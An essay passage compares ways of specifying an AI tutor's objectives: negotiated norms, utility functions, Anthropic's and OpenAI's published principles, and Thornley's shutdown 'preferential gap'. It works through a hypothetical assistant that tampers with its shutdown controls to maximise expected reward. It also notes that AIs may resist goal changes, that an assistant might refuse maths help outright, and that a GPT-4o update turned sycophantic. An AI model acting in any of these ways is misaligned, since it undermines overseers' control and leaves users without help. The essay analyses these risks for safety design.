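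Tan and colleagues propose that designers instead start from the norms that the people affected negotiate for each AI's role. In Ben's case, pupils, parents and teachers might agree that a tutor should give hints first, show a worked solution once the pupil has made an honest attempt, and never write work for the pupil to hand in as their own.

This approach needs little from decision theory. Reward functions are still useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Designers make the value judgments when they decide that the assistant is a tutor and not an answering service, choose who takes part in the negotiation, and settle what counts as a fair agreement.

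Existing norms can be unjust, and people can agree to them because they see no alternative. Leela, for example, had come to accept the rule that only men could mould bricks, which was also a norm about roles. Supporters of the approach can answer that the test is what people could agree to on fair terms, not what they put up with. Tan and colleagues favour "contractualist" methods, which look for principles that people could justify to one another. The kiln's owner would find it hard to justify his rule to Leela if she could bargain as his equal. This reply seems right, but it depends on a moral idea of fairness that no axiom of rational choice contains.

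### Could a utility function represent these norms?

Defenders of utility theory can say that Tan and colleagues have shown only that simple utility functions are inadequate, because a rich enough function could represent any norm.

The tutor might have a norm of showing a solution only after Ben has tried the problem. A reward that depends only on what is now on the screen can't express this norm, because the screen looks the same whether he tried or not. Tan and colleagues criticize the reward functions common in reinforcement learning for this limitation. But designers can make the reward also depend on a record of Ben's attempts. They could also assign utilities to whole histories, as Shah's proof does, giving 1 to every history in which the tutor follows the norm and 0 to the rest.

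There are exceptions. A single utility function can't represent a preferential gap, though a set of them can, if the agent prefers A to B only when every function in the set ranks A higher. Expected utility also can't represent a principle so strict that it violates continuity, as the polite boy's might. But the defenders are right about any norm that simply divides complete histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

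Designers could write down the norm for a tutoring assistant as a utility function once they knew what it was. They could just as easily write a function that assigns 1 to histories in which the assistant hands over every answer at once. Both functions are coherent, so to choose between them designers need evidence about how pupils learn and a view about what schooling is for.

The critique of preference satisfaction is therefore strong as a claim about where the content of utility functions should come from, though weak as a claim about what they can express. We can also fit a utility function to what Ben picks at nine in the evening, but it is a poor guide to how a tutor should behave because Ben wasn't considering that question when he picked.

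Writing norms as utilities helps by forcing designers to state how much of one thing they would give up for another. The risk is that an assistant that maximises its chance of never breaking the norm might refuse to help with maths at all, since that is the surest way to avoid breaking it. Designers could also penalise such refusals, but only if they anticipate them.

### Written principles

The companies behind Claude and ChatGPT publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access Claude models. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, uses it in training, and aims to make all its other guidance consistent with it. The version published in January 2026 is 84 pages long and discusses the reasons behind the values, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor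 Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be "broadly safe", meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development, and "broadly ethical".

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the document's chain of command, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the Model Spec's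 rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's document.

Neither company's approach requires a table of utilities. But decision theory can become relevant again during training if developers score a model's answers by how well they fit the text and use reinforcement learning to raise the score.

The value judgments are in the text itself, above all in how it ranks principles that conflict. Under OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec, which covers conflicts very like Ben's, GPT should consider how a user might respond after seeing overlooked consequences or having time to think. It may point out that a harder choice would better serve the user's deeper commitments, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. Ben's assistant would therefore remind him that he wanted to get better at maths, offer hints, and give him the answers if he still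 asked. If his school had set up the assistant and forbidden full answers, the school's instruction would come first.

A model that relied more on character than on rules would have to use more of its own judgment. If Ben was exhausted, it might help him finish tonight, then suggest working through the problems on Saturday. That flexibility is attractive, but it makes the model harder for Ben's parents to predict.

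The main objection to written principles is that they settle only the easy cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. OpenAI's example of a user who might regret sending an angry email is fairly easy, but Ben's case is harder because he may never regret getting the answers if they stop him from caring about maths.

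OpenAI can reply that no text covers everything, and that it wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. This aim is reasonable, but it relies heavily on training, which doesn't always produce what the text describes. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's own specification prohibited this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution.

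### Leaving gaps on purpose

Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the rest of an AI's goals turn out badly. Suppose the company that runs Ben's assistant may switch it off in December or in June, and the assistant wants to teach as many topics as possible. It can make a December shutdown less likely by tampering with the company's controls, but that would use the time it needs to teach one topic.

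| | Topics if it stops in December | Topics if it stops in June | Chance of stopping in December | Expected topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the controls alone | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| Tamper with them | 9 | 29 | 10% | 27 |

An assistant that maximises the expected number of topics will tamper with the controls. Thornley would instead train it to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer 10 topics by December to 9, and 30 by June to 29, but would have no preference between 10 by December and 30 by June. This is a preferential gap, like the charity AI's. If the assistant also never picks an option that is worse than another whichever month it stops in, it will leave the controls alone.

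Thornley and colleagues have tried training this into simple agents. They give an agent the same small task repeatedly and reduce its reward whenever it chooses a running time it has chosen before. The agents learn to vary how long they run while still doing the task well at each length.

The proposal gives up completeness but keeps transitivity and the idea that agents should avoid dominated options. The designers make a value judgment when they choose which options to leave unranked. They have decided that people should be able to stop the assistant in December even if it would have taught Ben twenty more topics by June.

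The gap covers little, since an assistant that doesn't mind stopping could still teach Ben badly until someone stopped it, and might resist a company that wanted to change what it teaches. Training might also fail to produce the gap in a more capable AI, or the AI might later lose it. Thornley argues that a lack of preference about running time is much simpler to describe and reward than human values are, so training is more likely to get it right. People who can still switch an AI off may also be able to fix their other mistakes. These are good reasons to include the gap as a safeguard, though experiments on simple agents are weak evidence about advanced ones.

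A gap about shutdown doesn't settle how the assistant should help Ben with his homework. Designers could extend the idea by having the assistant compare outcomes only when Ben ends up with the same tastes in both. Ben would rate answers at 0 whatever his tastes, but he would rate hints at 6 if he grows to care about maths and at −4 if he doesn't. Because the better option depends on his eventual tastes, the assistant would have no preference between hints and answers. It would still prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one, since Ben would prefer that in either case. This assistant has no incentive to steer Ben, but it also has no reason to help him become the person he wishes he were.

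### Where the recommendations differ

| Approach | What the assistant does tonight | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Asks Ben, or gives hints without asking if it doubts his reply | Which of Ben's choices the designers count as mistakes |
| Norms for tutors | Gives hints, then a worked solution after he has tried | What pupils, parents and teachers agree a tutor is for |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Reminds Ben of his wish, then does as he asks unless the school forbids it | Whose instructions take priority |
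| Gap about Ben's future tastes | Either | Whatever default the designers add |

If Ben had never said that he wished he cared more about maths, an AI in an assistance game would lower its estimate of how much he values learning, and might give him the answers. The tutor's norms would still require hints, because they concern how tutors treat pupils in general.

Suppose instead that the assistant is 99% sure Ben will be grateful for hints next year. In an assistance game, it would probably give them without asking. Under the Model Spec, it should still let him choose unless a school ban applies, because OpenAI objects to the model deciding for him even when its forecast is good. A better forecast can't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a fourteen-year-old has the right to make this particular mistake.

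### Who makes the remaining choices?

AI companies currently make most of these decisions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and doesn't want its models to pursue it independently. It also explains why the company avoids "adjudicating morality". This restraint leaves more decisions to users, but ranking OpenAI above the school and the school above Ben is already a moral judgment about authority.

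Different people have a good claim to different parts of the decision. Ben knows best how tired he is and what he hopes to become. His teacher knows more about what happens to pupils who copy answers, and his parents are responsible for him. The company has no special insight into these things, but only it can make sure the AI tutor never deceives him. A sensible division would let the company fix a few limits, let schools and families set the tutor's norms within them, and give Ben more control as he gets older.

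The people who specify an AI's objectives won't get everything right at the start, so they need to be able to change their minds. Publishing the specification helps, because outsiders can compare versions and object. OpenAI's October revision removed principles about loving humanity and being curious. The company described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks the principles were never matters of style. The revision also let users override a rule about controlling side effects, which they couldn't do before. If OpenAI had kept its specification private, few people outside the company could have argued about either change.

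But changing the text is easier than changing the models. A model already in use will keep behaving as before until the company retrains or replaces it. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that the constitution and the discussion of it will spread through the data used to train later models, so future versions of Claude will know if Anthropic has changed it. An AI with a stable goal may also resist losing it. Both companies therefore ask their models to accept human oversight, and KIberblick reports that the new Model Spec prohibits GPT from evading monitoring, correction or shutdown. These instructions need to work before anyone discovers that the other principles were wrong.

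Companies can also consult the models. Several Claude models contributed to the constitution, and they may well notice gaps and contradictions that people miss. Their approval is weaker evidence, because Anthropic trains Claude to share the values it would be approving.

The people who revise the objectives may change too. Pupils who grow up with study assistants that give quick answers may see nothing wrong with this and vote to keep the assistants as they are. A school could guard against this by writing down in advance what it hopes the assistant will achieve, such as helping pupils learn to solve new problems unaided. It could also have some classes work without the assistant for a term and compare the results.
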